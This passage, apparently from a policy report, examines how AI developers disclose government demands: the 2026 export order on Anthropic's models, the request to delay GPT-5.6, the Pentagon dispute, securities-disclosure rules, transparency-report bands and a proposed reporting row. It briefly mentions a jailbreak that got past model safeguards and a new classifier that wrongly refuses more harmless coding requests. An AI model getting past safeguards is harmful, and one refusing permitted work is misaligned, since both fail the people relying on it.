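The first version of Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the night of 12 June, had no comment from Anthropic, which suggests that officials or others were already talking to the press. Anthropic published a statement later that night, giving the time and scope of the order and objecting to it. The company could say little about the reason for the order because the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of wording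 requests that gets past a model's safeguards.

The statement also did not reproduce the letter. Bloomberg obtained and published a copy, and its report is still available in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick demanded a licence application for transfers to any "foreign person", wherever located, until further notice. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, and he too gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary.

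Once the text of the letter was public, lawyers could test its legal grounds. Just Security, working only from Anthropic's announcement, had correctly guessed the statute but explained the letters as a tool against weapons of mass destruction. The published letter in fact relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, and on a rule about products that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown pointed out that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The military-intelligence rule also applies only to particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas this order covered foreigners from everywhere. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and considered the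 legal authority plausible, though he found the facts unclear.

Anthropic did not sue, but Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada who had used Fable 5, asked a court to throw out the order as beyond the government's powers. A customer can hardly bring such a case if it believes its supplier withdrew the product for commercial reasons.

Even the four House members from both parties who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June relied on "publicly available accounts" and talks with experts to describe the order. Several of the 12 questions in their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), concerned what had happened before the order, including when officials had first raised concerns with Anthropic and through what channel, whether anyone had asked the company to pause voluntarily, and whether other developers had received similar letters.

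An anonymous official had already told Axios that the administration sent the letter after trying and failing to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic's statement of 12 June does not mention such a request. It says the company had worked with the government for weeks before launch to test Fable's safeguards. Both accounts could be true.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June in a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate, and for four days the public had almost no idea what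 the company had promised.

The order ended on 30 June. Lutnick announced its withdrawal on X (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic described some of the terms in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing power for government research. It had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, "working closely with the government". The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

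That last change altered how the product behaves, although the original order was about access. Anthropic had reason to explain it, since programmers would have noticed the extra refusals. The company also had reason to present the episode favourably. It reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the single exploit in Amazon's report. A senior official told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company had handled the problem recklessly, and Kessler later said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Anthropic's version is easier to check because the company named the models it tested.

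HSF Kramer concludes that negotiating with the department may work better than suing it, and eighteen days is faster than most lawsuits. But Anthropic also had public support while its engineers met officials. More than 80 security executives and experts had signed an open letter on its side, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, and the House letter and a customer's lawsuit also supported it. It is hard to say how much of the result came from cooperation and how much from publicity.

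### The request to hold back GPT-5.6

OpenAI received a request rather than an order, before any customer had the product. On Wednesday, 24 June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners first because the federal government had asked it to. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The Information reported both statements. Within hours, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) traced the request to two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. They made the request while the administration was still building a review framework. The administration has not published the framework and now faces a lawsuit over it.

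*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the arrangement on Friday, 26 June. Altman had told staff in a memo that the government would be approving customers, but the official announcement used milder wording, describing trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Someone who read only the announcement might have thought that OpenAI chose the partners and sent officials a list. About 20 organisations were included, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

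Altman told staff that agreeing was the best way to get a wide release as soon as possible. A person familiar with the company's thinking said in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* that it was unhappy about the delay but expected it to be temporary. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* suggests that the government's involvement also gave OpenAI political cover, since critics would find it harder to blame the company alone if something went wrong. OpenAI would also have known what had happened to Anthropic less than two weeks earlier.

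The restrictions ended on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the following day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that a White House official objected to the suggestion that the administration had given a "green light", because OpenAI had never needed permission. The official was right as a matter of law, so a customer who wanted to challenge the delay had no order to take to court.

Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick and other senior officials, but Fortune (2026) reported that he did not say what they were. They could have been extra filters against hacking requests, new rules about customers or changes to the model's training. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days before its order, so its users could compare the old version with the new one. The general public could not do this with GPT-5.6 because they never had an earlier version.

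Axios described the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. That may be wrong if the failed attempt to make Anthropic pause came before Fable 5 launched.

### Refusing the Pentagon in public

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began in the autumn of 2025, when the department insisted on a new contract clause allowing "all lawful uses" of Anthropic's model, Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under a usage policy that banned the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

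The fullest account of what followed is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). For weeks the two sides exchanged draft wording by email while arguing in public. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum in January requiring an "any lawful use" clause in the department's AI contracts, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay and gave an interview. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave the company until 5pm on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. These threats were close to opposite, since Hegseth would be treating the company as dangerous in one case and indispensable in the other.

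Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that nobody doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with the company. A formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic's agreement with the department had been worth at most $200 million. But in court the company presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

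Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown as the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought an "approval role" in operational decisions, questioned one use of its technology, and behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

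The California court found little to support this. No one disputed that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The "approval role" was an offer to grant exceptions to the two bans if the department phoned to ask. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and was relying mainly on a loss of trust. The court ruled on 27 August that the measures were unlawful retaliation for protected speech, and that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before imposing them.

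In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different procurement statute. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during a conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the statute or the Constitution, and the court found "ample support" for his decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because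 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

How risky it is for a developer to announce a demand depends a good deal on why Anthropic was punished. If it was punished for refusing, a company that refused quietly would be in the same danger, and speaking out would add little risk. The appeals court's April order gives this explanation some support because it traces the designation to Anthropic's refusal (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). If Anthropic was punished for the publicity, silence is safer, and Michael's complaint about the press is evidence for this explanation. The California ruling protects companies that criticise the government, but a cautious lawyer would not rely on it heavily while the other designation stands. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands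 the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the September ruling leaves other contractors less certain of what might count as a supply-chain risk.

The lawsuits made public some documents that neither side had planned to publish. One was an email in which Michael told Amodei "I think we are very close here", sent the morning after the designation. Another was the formal determination, which Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court it had received only on 19 March, ten days after it sued. The government used a leaked memo in which Amodei had told his staff that the safety terms in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal were "safety theater". When executives describe a dispute in a staff memo, the memo is likely to be used as evidence.

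### What investors have to be told

Securities law can lead a company to disclose a government demand it would rather not discuss. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has twice revealed export-licence demands this way. On Friday, 26 August 2022, the government told it that its A100 and H100 chips now needed a licence for China. Nvidia disclosed this the following Wednesday in a filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. The disclosure did not prevent a concession. A day later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022), the company announced that officials had authorised exports it needed to continue developing the H100.

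The same thing happened with a later chip, the H20. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025) records that the government told the company about a new licence requirement on 9 April 2025 and said on 14 April that it would last indefinitely. Nvidia filed the form on 15 April and warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. It later put the actual figure at $4.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). Data Center Dynamics notes that, before the filing, news reports had claimed that the administration had dropped the idea after Nvidia's chief executive attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago. Nvidia knew that investors who believed those reports were mistaken about a matter worth billions of dollars.

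Nvidia filed on the fourth business day under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K, a voluntary heading for "other events". US-listed companies use Form 8-K to report important news between their quarterly accounts, and they must report certain listed events within four business days. A private government demand is not on the list, so that deadline did not apply to Nvidia.

American companies have no general duty to publish everything important as soon as they learn it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main anti-fraud rule on misleading statements, although a half-truth can. In its routine reports, however, a listed company must describe the material risks to its business and any known trend likely to affect its results. It must also report significant legal proceedings, including those it knows a government authority is considering. Information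 is "material" if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company also risks liability if it describes something as a mere possibility after it has happened, so a developer that had already received an export order could not safely write only that governments "may" restrict its models.

A company preparing to list its shares faces similar questions in its registration statement, and investors can sue over material omissions without proving intent to deceive. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share offering weeks before the June order. In a confidential filing, the company first sends a draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose staff comment in private. It must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. A company could therefore disclose an order in its draft months before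 the public saw it.

These rules apply differently to the three test cases. A two-month hold on the model that can attack hospital software might cost a specialist AI company a large part of a quarter's revenue, so the company would probably have to disclose something. If it attributed the delay to "further testing" and left out the official's call, it would risk telling a half-truth. The same delay at Google might be too small to matter in the accounts of its parent, Alphabet. It costs almost nothing to fine-tune a chatbot to call a referendum lawful, or to search the logs for people who asked about a leaked document. A lawyer could argue that investors would care about the scandal if either came out, but few companies would volunteer a disclosure on that basis.

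The Securities Exchange Act also has a national security exemption, in section 13(b)(3), which releases a company only from its duties to keep accurate books and records and to maintain proper accounting controls. It applies when the company is cooperating with the head of a federal agency responsible for national security, on that person's specific written directive and under presidential authority. Each directive must state the facts it covers, and it expires after a year unless the agency head renews it. The agency keeps a file of its directives and sends the congressional intelligence committees a summary every October. In 2006 President George W. Bush assigned his role in authorising the directives to the director of national intelligence.

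So the exemption might let a developer disguise payments for secret work in its ledgers, but it does not allow the company to mislead investors or excuse it from describing material risks. A separate rule keeps classified information out of securities filings and requires a statement from the government agency instead. Neither provision covers an unclassified "is informed" letter by default, which is why Nvidia could write plainly about the one it received.

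### If nobody had lost access

Anthropic could hardly have kept quiet about the June order, because it had just switched off a product that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people. The order restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. It may not have to do that next time. During the dispute, the company changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality, as HSF Kramer noticed. A developer with that information could enforce an order against the nationals of one country, who might see only an error message.

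No service stopped in the GPT-5.6 case, and the request became public within about a day only because Altman told his staff the real reason and some of them talked. Without the leak, outsiders could easily have taken the limited launch for voluntary caution, and perhaps praised OpenAI for it. In April, Anthropic had chosen to release an earlier version of Mythos to a few selected partners for similar security reasons.

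The failed request to Anthropic also became public, because an official mentioned it in an interview to justify the order that followed. Had Anthropic agreed to wait, there would have been no order and probably no interview, and customers would not have noticed a delay because they would have had no launch date. Successful requests leave less evidence than failed ones, so the known cases probably make developers look more defiant than they are.

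A demand about training would be even harder to spot. Anthropic described its new classifier because the dispute was already public and users would run into it. If officials had quietly asked for the same classifier in May, programmers would have seen a few more refusals in June and complained that the company was overcautious, as many were already doing.

Developers now have more reason to reach agreement with officials early. Kessler told the House hearing in July that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not voluntarily show it to the government first. A company that takes this as a warning will settle its differences with officials before launch, when customers have nothing to lose.

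## Publishing counts in transparency reports

A transparency report counts all the demands of a certain kind that a company received over several months, whereas an announcement discloses only one. Most of these demands concern a single customer in a single criminal case, and companies would never announce them individually. Companies in the United States publish these reports voluntarily and choose their own layout, as Bellon, Haller and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters*. Readers therefore have to check what each company counts before comparing reports.

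### How a company compiles the figures

OpenAI makes police and government agencies submit every request for user data through a single web portal. A request must have a legal basis, identify the account and name the period it covers. An American agency needs a subpoena or something stronger to get account records, and a warrant or its equivalent to get prompts and answers. The company hands over data or refuses, and the outcomes go into a table with rows like these:

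- Non-content requests seek account information, such as a user's name, email address, payment details and transaction history.
- Content requests seek what the user typed or uploaded and what the model produced.
- Emergency requests ask the company to disclose data voluntarily, without court papers, because somebody may die or be seriously hurt.
- Preservation requests, which Anthropic lists and OpenAI's table does not, ask the company to keep data it might otherwise delete while police obtain the papers they need.

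For each row, the company usually gives the number of requests, the number that led it to disclose data, and the number of accounts. Apple counts each request in the period in which it arrives, including requests it rejects. It counts a request again if the agency returns with amended papers, so two requests may belong to one investigation. A single request may also name dozens of people.

The accounts column is the most useful for the access example. A warrant for everybody who asked a chatbot about the leaked defence document would count as one content request but could add thousands of accounts. OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in response to 62 requests in the second half of 2025, so an increase of thousands would stand out, although readers would not learn what the government had asked for.

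A company can still count an ordinary warrant in its transparency tables when a gag order bars it from telling the user. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* counted 81,064 American requests in the first half of 2025, of which 77.3%, or about 62,700, came with such an order. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives an equivalent percentage in its tables, though it would show how often their users have no chance to object.

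### From the 2013 leaks to a statute

Google and Twitter were the first companies to publish transparency reports, according to Bellon and colleagues. They could disclose little about national-security demands. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents about the agency's surveillance, and the companies named in them wanted to show how many customers were affected. That month, officials allowed Facebook (2013) to include national-security requests in its figures for the first time, but only within a single range that also covered every ordinary police request.

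Google asked the government for permission to publish more, and a week later petitioned the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. A timeline by EFF, the digital-rights group, records that Yahoo, Microsoft, LinkedIn and Facebook filed similar motions and that Apple supported them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2014) describes two options the government had meanwhile offered companies. A company could publish one total for all demands, in bands of 1,000, or it could publish the exact number of criminal demands and the number of NSLs in bands of 1,000, as long as it left out FISA orders.

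The two sides settled on 27 January 2014. The director of national intelligence declassified the totals, and the five companies dropped their cases. A company could now report NSLs and FISA orders separately in bands of 1,000, or combine them in bands of 250. Reporting of criminal demands was "subject to no restrictions". A week later, Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook, LinkedIn and Tumblr published their first figures under the deal, as Liedtke (2014) reported in *Internet firms release data on NSA requests*.

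The Justice Department told the court that these terms also set the limits for "other similarly situated companies," even though they had not taken part in the talks. Twitter, now X, sued for the right to publish more and lost, and the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal in January 2024, according to Reuters' *US Supreme Court rejects X Corp's surveillance disclosure challenge* (2024).

Congress turned the settlement into law in 2015 and added two narrower bands. Microsoft's *US National Security Orders Report* reflects the change, with ranges that shrink from 1,000 to 500 at the start of that year.

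### The four formats

The resulting statute is section 1874 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, which FindLaw reproduces. It lets a company that is under a secrecy duty choose one of four formats:

| Band width | What the company can report separately | How often | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | NSLs, FISA demands for content and FISA demands for non-content data, with targeted accounts for each | Every six months | None for NSLs; 180 days for FISA; 540 days for a first FISA demand about a new product |
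| 500 | The same | Every six months | The same |
| 250 | One total for all demands and one for all targeted accounts | Every six months | None |
| 100 | One total for all demands and one for all targeted accounts | Every year | One year |

The legal unit is the "customer selector", an identifier such as an email address or telephone number, but companies usually report the number of selectors as the number of accounts. The 1,000 format also lets a company break down its non-content account figures by legal authority, which is almost the only reason to prefer it to the 500 format.

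Every format gives more of one kind of detail and less of another. Apple explains that it uses bands of 500 and waits six months to publish because it must do so to list FISA content and non-content orders separately. A company that wants the narrowest band has to combine all types of demand into one total and wait a year.

The lowest band in all four formats starts at zero. The bottom of the printed range is the true number rounded down to a multiple of the band's width. With bands of 100, a company prints 0-99 whether it received no demands or 99. The two options in the 2014 settlement had the same flaw, and EFF noted at the time that neither let a provider say definitively that it had received no NSLs. Some companies make that statement anyway, outside the bands, and the section on warrant canaries discusses its value.

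Section 1874 expressly leaves the government and a company free to agree on another way of publishing the numbers. H.R. 7901, a 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress, contains a section on allowing more granular totals.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures

Both companies publish exact numbers of ordinary requests.

| Company and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
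| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, requests for what people had typed into its products rose elevenfold in 18 months, from 13 in the second half of 2024 to 75 in the second half of 2025 and 146 in the first half of 2026. Investigators may have learned that chat histories make good evidence, or there may have been more users to investigate. The reports don't give the number of users alongside the requests, so readers cannot work out a rate.

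The figures also show how often each company disclosed data. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of content requests and 65% of non-content requests, but only one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic disclosed data in response to both of its content requests and seven of its 20 non-content requests. A company may disclose nothing because it resisted, because it had no matching account, or because the police withdrew the request, so Anthropic's lower rate for non-content requests is not good evidence that it resists more.

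OpenAI reports national-security demands in bands of 250. For the second half of 2025, it reported 0-249 demands affecting 0-249 accounts. It received 309 ordinary requests in the same period, so the number of secret demands could have been anywhere from zero to about four-fifths of that. The reported range would be the same even if demands had risen from three in one half-year to 240 in the next.

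Anthropic uses the 100 format, and its report for the first half of 2025 shows how little even the narrowest band reveals. Anthropic reported zero in every row for ordinary requests, and 0-99 national-security demands targeting 0-99 accounts in 2024. Because 0-99 is the lowest range the format allows, the entry isn't evidence that the FBI had contacted Anthropic, though a reader unfamiliar with the law might take it as a hint. Anthropic had reported the same range for 2023.

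Anthropic's figure is also out of date by the time it appears. The 100 format covers a full year and the company must wait another year before publishing it, so the figure for 2025 cannot appear until the end of December 2026. An order received in January 2025 would take almost two years to enter the published total. OpenAI's format has no such delay, but it uses wider ranges. If each company received 120 demands, Anthropic would eventually have to report 100-199, while OpenAI would still report 0-249.

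### The 540-day rule for new products

Section 1874, which predates the popularity of chatbots, imposes an extra delay that could apply to new AI products. When a company receives its first FISA order for a particular product, reports in the 1,000 or 500 format must omit that order for 540 days. The rule does not apply to "an enhancement to or iteration of" a product that is already public. A new version of an existing chatbot would probably fall under that exception, but an AI agent that operates a user's browser might count as a new product.

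The government wanted the delay so that targets could not learn from the published counts that it had begun watching a particular service. The 2014 settlement set the delay at two years and applied it only to orders that officials designated "New Capability Orders". A company could say in general terms that its figures might or might not include delayed orders, provided it did not confirm having any.

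Google uses bands of 500, so the 540-day rule applies to it. If it had received its first order for a new AI product on 1 January 2026, it could not count that order before 25 June 2027. The two formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use don't include this rule, so a first order about a new product would enter their totals on the normal schedule. But readers would see no difference, because both companies publish ranges that start at zero.

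### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The bands are much more informative about large companies. Google's *US national security requests* page reports 0-499 FISA requests for content in the second half of 2023, affecting 118,000 to 118,499 accounts. A range of 500 is less than half a percent of that number of accounts, but it hides almost everything about a company with few targets. Google's figures go back to 2009, when the range was 2,000 to 2,499 accounts, so readers can see a roughly fiftyfold rise.

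The number of requests dropped into the lowest band in 2019 while the number of accounts continued to grow. Counting orders is therefore a poor way to measure surveillance. In its annual statistics, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) counts one order covering four targets as one order, and four orders against one target as four. It estimates that traditional FISA orders had 606 targets in 2025. ODNI sorts these statistics by legal authority, not by company, so they cannot show how many of the 606 used a chatbot.

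Some of Google's NSL ranges start above zero. The range for the second half of 2018 is 23-499, apparently because Google was later allowed to publish some of the letters and raised the bottom of the range to match. An AI company allowed to publish one letter could likewise change its range from 0-99 to 1-99, so readers would know the number was not zero.

Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* reports 0 to 499 FISA orders for content in the first half of 2025, affecting 33,500 to 33,999 accounts. It warns that the account figure overstates the number of people affected, since one person may have several accounts. Meta's *Government Requests for User Data* page says the company also uses ranges of 500 and publishes FISA figures after a six-month delay.

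None of these three companies lists its AI products separately in its national-security figures. Google would count a FISA order for Gemini conversations together with orders for email, documents and photographs. Meta lists Facebook, Messenger, Instagram, WhatsApp and Oculus as products its report covers. The list doesn't include Meta's AI assistant, but it may not be complete. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are easier to interpret in this respect because almost everything they sell is AI.

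xAI, the company behind Grok, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), discloses the least. Its page for law enforcement sets out how to serve a warrant but gives no counts. The transparency report xAI published for 2025 counts requests that users made under California's privacy law, including 229,589 downloads of their own data, rather than government demands. Its sister platform X reports government requests for information and for the removal of posts, so the group is already familiar with the practice.

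| Company | National-security format | What readers can learn about AI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bands of 250, combined | Exact ordinary requests; at most 249 secret demands in the second half of 2025 |
| Anthropic | Bands of 100, combined, a year late | Exact ordinary requests; at most 99 secret demands in 2024 |
| Google | Bands of 500, FISA and NSLs separate | Large totals with no separate figure for Gemini |
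| Microsoft | Bands of 500, FISA and NSLs separate | Large totals with no separate figure for Copilot |
| Meta | Bands of 500, FISA and NSLs separate | Large totals with no separate figure for its AI assistant |
| xAI | No counts on its law-enforcement page | Nothing about government demands |

### What happened when researchers added up the numbers

Publishing totals is meant to ensure that somebody notices if the government starts to abuse its powers. Bellon and colleagues, at the University of California, San Diego, tested this for NSLs by collecting everything the public can see: the government's own statistics, reports from 55 American companies and the letters that companies had published after their gags ended. Some reports were in blog posts or support forums, others were low-quality images, and some links no longer worked.

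Of the 55 companies, 41 gave some information about NSLs. The researchers had to exclude 17 companies' reports because those reports gave only a combined total for NSLs and FISA orders. OpenAI and Anthropic also use combined formats, so a researcher repeating the study today could not use their numbers either.

The researchers then compared the company reports with the government's count. Even if every company had received the highest number in its range, the total would be smaller than the number of letters the government said it had issued. The remaining letters must have gone to companies that publish no usable figures. The midpoints of the companies' ranges rose and fell roughly in step with the official count, which is mildly reassuring. Nearly all the letters are still secret, and companies had published only 0.3% of those issued from 2015 to 2020.

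The study also found two errors in government figures that should have matched across two official reports. For 2019, one report gave the number of requests for subscriber information as 19,601 instead of 19,061, probably because someone swapped two digits. For 2021, the other report gave the total number of requests for information as 39,214 instead of 31,825, which was 23% too high. The researchers found no sign that anyone had publicly noted either discrepancy. Officials corrected both after the researchers wrote to them.

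These were clerical errors, and nothing suggests that officials meant to mislead anyone. But the larger one stayed in a published government report for years before a team of academics found it. Very few people seem to check such totals, which makes the totals less likely to expose abuse. Company figures are even harder to check, because outsiders have no second set of numbers for any one company.

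### When the government needs no request

A count can also be low because officials can get the information without asking the company for it. In 2014 Vodafone, a telecoms company that then had about 400 million customers, published a report on the demands it had received in 29 countries. It covered the year to March 2014, and Vodafone counted only interceptions and requests for communications records, not orders to block websites.

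Vodafone's most important disclosure was that authorities in a small number of countries had their own permanent link into its network. *Vodafone's Transparency Report*, by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, quotes the company's explanation that in those countries it "will not receive any form of demand" for interception. An accurate count of these demands would therefore be zero where surveillance was least restricted. DW reported that Vodafone withheld the countries' names for legal reasons.

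According to Internet Policy Review's *Vodafone and the number game*, many of the 29 countries forbade operators to publish even totals, and only nine governments published their own statistics.

AI developers could end up in the same position if they give governments standing access to their systems. Anthropic promised government partners expanded early access when the export order ended in June 2026, though the promise covers models and safeguards, not customers' conversations. Still, once officials have such access, they can use it repeatedly without sending the company anything it would log as a request. A developer could report that the arrangement exists and what it covers, which would be more useful than a count.

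### The demands that no row counts

All the rows described so far count demands for information about users. Of the three test cases, only the search for people who asked about the leaked document would be counted. The ministry in the referendum example wants different answers from the chatbot, and the telephone caller wants a developer to hold back a model for two months. Neither is asking for user data, so the tables would omit both requests.

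The tables in transparency reports miss both the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models and the request to limit GPT-5.6. OpenAI publicly objected to the request at the time, and Bernama reported its statement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". However, OpenAI's transparency page does not include the request in any of its figures for January to June 2026 (620, 146 and 28).

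Anthropic updated its transparency page on 23 July, three weeks after the export order ended. The page gives the number of accounts the company banned up to June 2026 and links to its reports on government data requests up to December 2025. It does not mention the order. Anthropic was not hiding the order, since it had already described it at length elsewhere. But anyone relying on the page for a list of government demands would have missed the most consequential one the company had received.

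OpenAI already has a procedure that comes closer. Its policy for government requests covers demands to remove or restrict content. Officials must send these demands in writing from a government email address and explain the legal basis. The company assesses the effect on human rights before it decides. It presumably keeps a record of these demands, but its half-yearly report does not include a count of them.

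### What the EU requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services that host or pass on what other people post or search for to count some of these demands. They must report the orders they receive from member states' authorities to act against illegal content or to provide information. They must also report user complaints, their own moderation decisions and their use of automated tools. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of customised chatbots, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. Anthropic publishes a similar report for certain features of Claude.ai.

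These reports avoid several of the problems that Bellon and colleagues encountered. Companies must use the same machine-readable template and keep the data available for at least five years. They enter a zero where nothing happened and leave a field blank only if it does not apply. OpenAI, for example, reported that it received zero orders from member states in 2025.

That zero covers only binding orders under two articles of the Act, so it would not include a data request that a European police force sent by another legal route, or anything from a government outside the EU. It would also leave out the ministry's letter about the referendum if the letter was only a request, so a government could avoid the statistics by asking informally. Even a binding order would have to concern illegal content, and it is not illegal to say that observers called a vote rigged.

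### A row for demands about models

Other companies already count more than data requests. Apple includes requests to restrict or delete accounts. Meta has separate reports on content it restricts under local law and on internet disruptions. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, lists government takedown demands by country and gives the share in which it removed something solely because of the demand (4% in the first half of 2025). Snowflake (2026), a cloud-data firm, also states in its report that it has not built a backdoor for any government, which is a statement about its product rather than a count of demands.

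An AI developer could add a row on the same pattern. A draft might read:

> **Demands about models** are orders, requests and proposed contract terms from any government, written or spoken, that asked the company to change what a model learns or says, change who may use it or for what purpose, or delay, restrict or withdraw a release. The company counts each demand once, in the period when it arrived, and states how many were binding and how many it followed in full or in part. The total excludes NSLs and FISA demands, which are included in the ranges above, and may exclude other demands that the company cannot lawfully count.

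The section 1874 bands do not stand in the way, because they apply only to NSLs and to orders and directives under FISA. Several demands from early 2026 that are already public would have belonged in this row:

| Type of demand | Example from January–June 2026 | Binding? | Followed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The Commerce Department's letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Access | The Pentagon's insistence that Anthropic drop its two remaining bans on use | No, but backed by threats | No |
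| Deployment | The White House request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 | No | Yes |
| Deployment | The request that Anthropic pause its release, as an official described it | No | No |

As far as the public record shows, no gag order covered any of these demands, so the companies could have counted them all. If a demand had not leaked, even a "1" in the deployment column would be valuable, because it would give journalists and members of Congress something to ask about. A nervous company would also find the number easier to publish because it would not reveal what the government wanted.

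If the surveillance court ordered a developer to alter a chatbot to watch a suspect, the company would have to count that as one FISA order within its band. Other secrecy rules, such as a confidentiality clause in a contract or the British gag on technical capability notices, could keep a demand out of the report. Microsoft says British law lets it publish the number of data requests in ranges of 500, after a six-month delay. That permission would not clearly cover a notice to change a product. Australia's exception for total counts would let a half-yearly report include the number of Australian notices. A cautious lawyer would probably leave out Indian blocking orders.

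The last sentence of the draft row covers these cases. It is based on the 2014 settlement, which let companies say in general terms that their figures might be incomplete. Without it, a company that received a British notice would have to publish a false number or break the law. The drawback is that a zero in the row would no longer mean that no government had asked for anything.

Companies would also have to decide what counts as a demand. The second export letter to Anthropic, on 26 June, loosened the first. It would count as a new demand under Apple's rule on amended papers, but might count as part of the first under the draft above. The case of the South Korean telecommunications company that lost its access to Mythos is harder to classify. If an official suggested cutting the company off, Anthropic received a demand about access and complied with it. If officials only described their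 worries and left Anthropic to draw its own conclusion, Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably record nothing. A company can publish its rule for such cases, as Apple does for amended requests, but outsiders would need to see the log of calls and letters to check whether the company had followed it.

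## Keeping and reading a warrant canary

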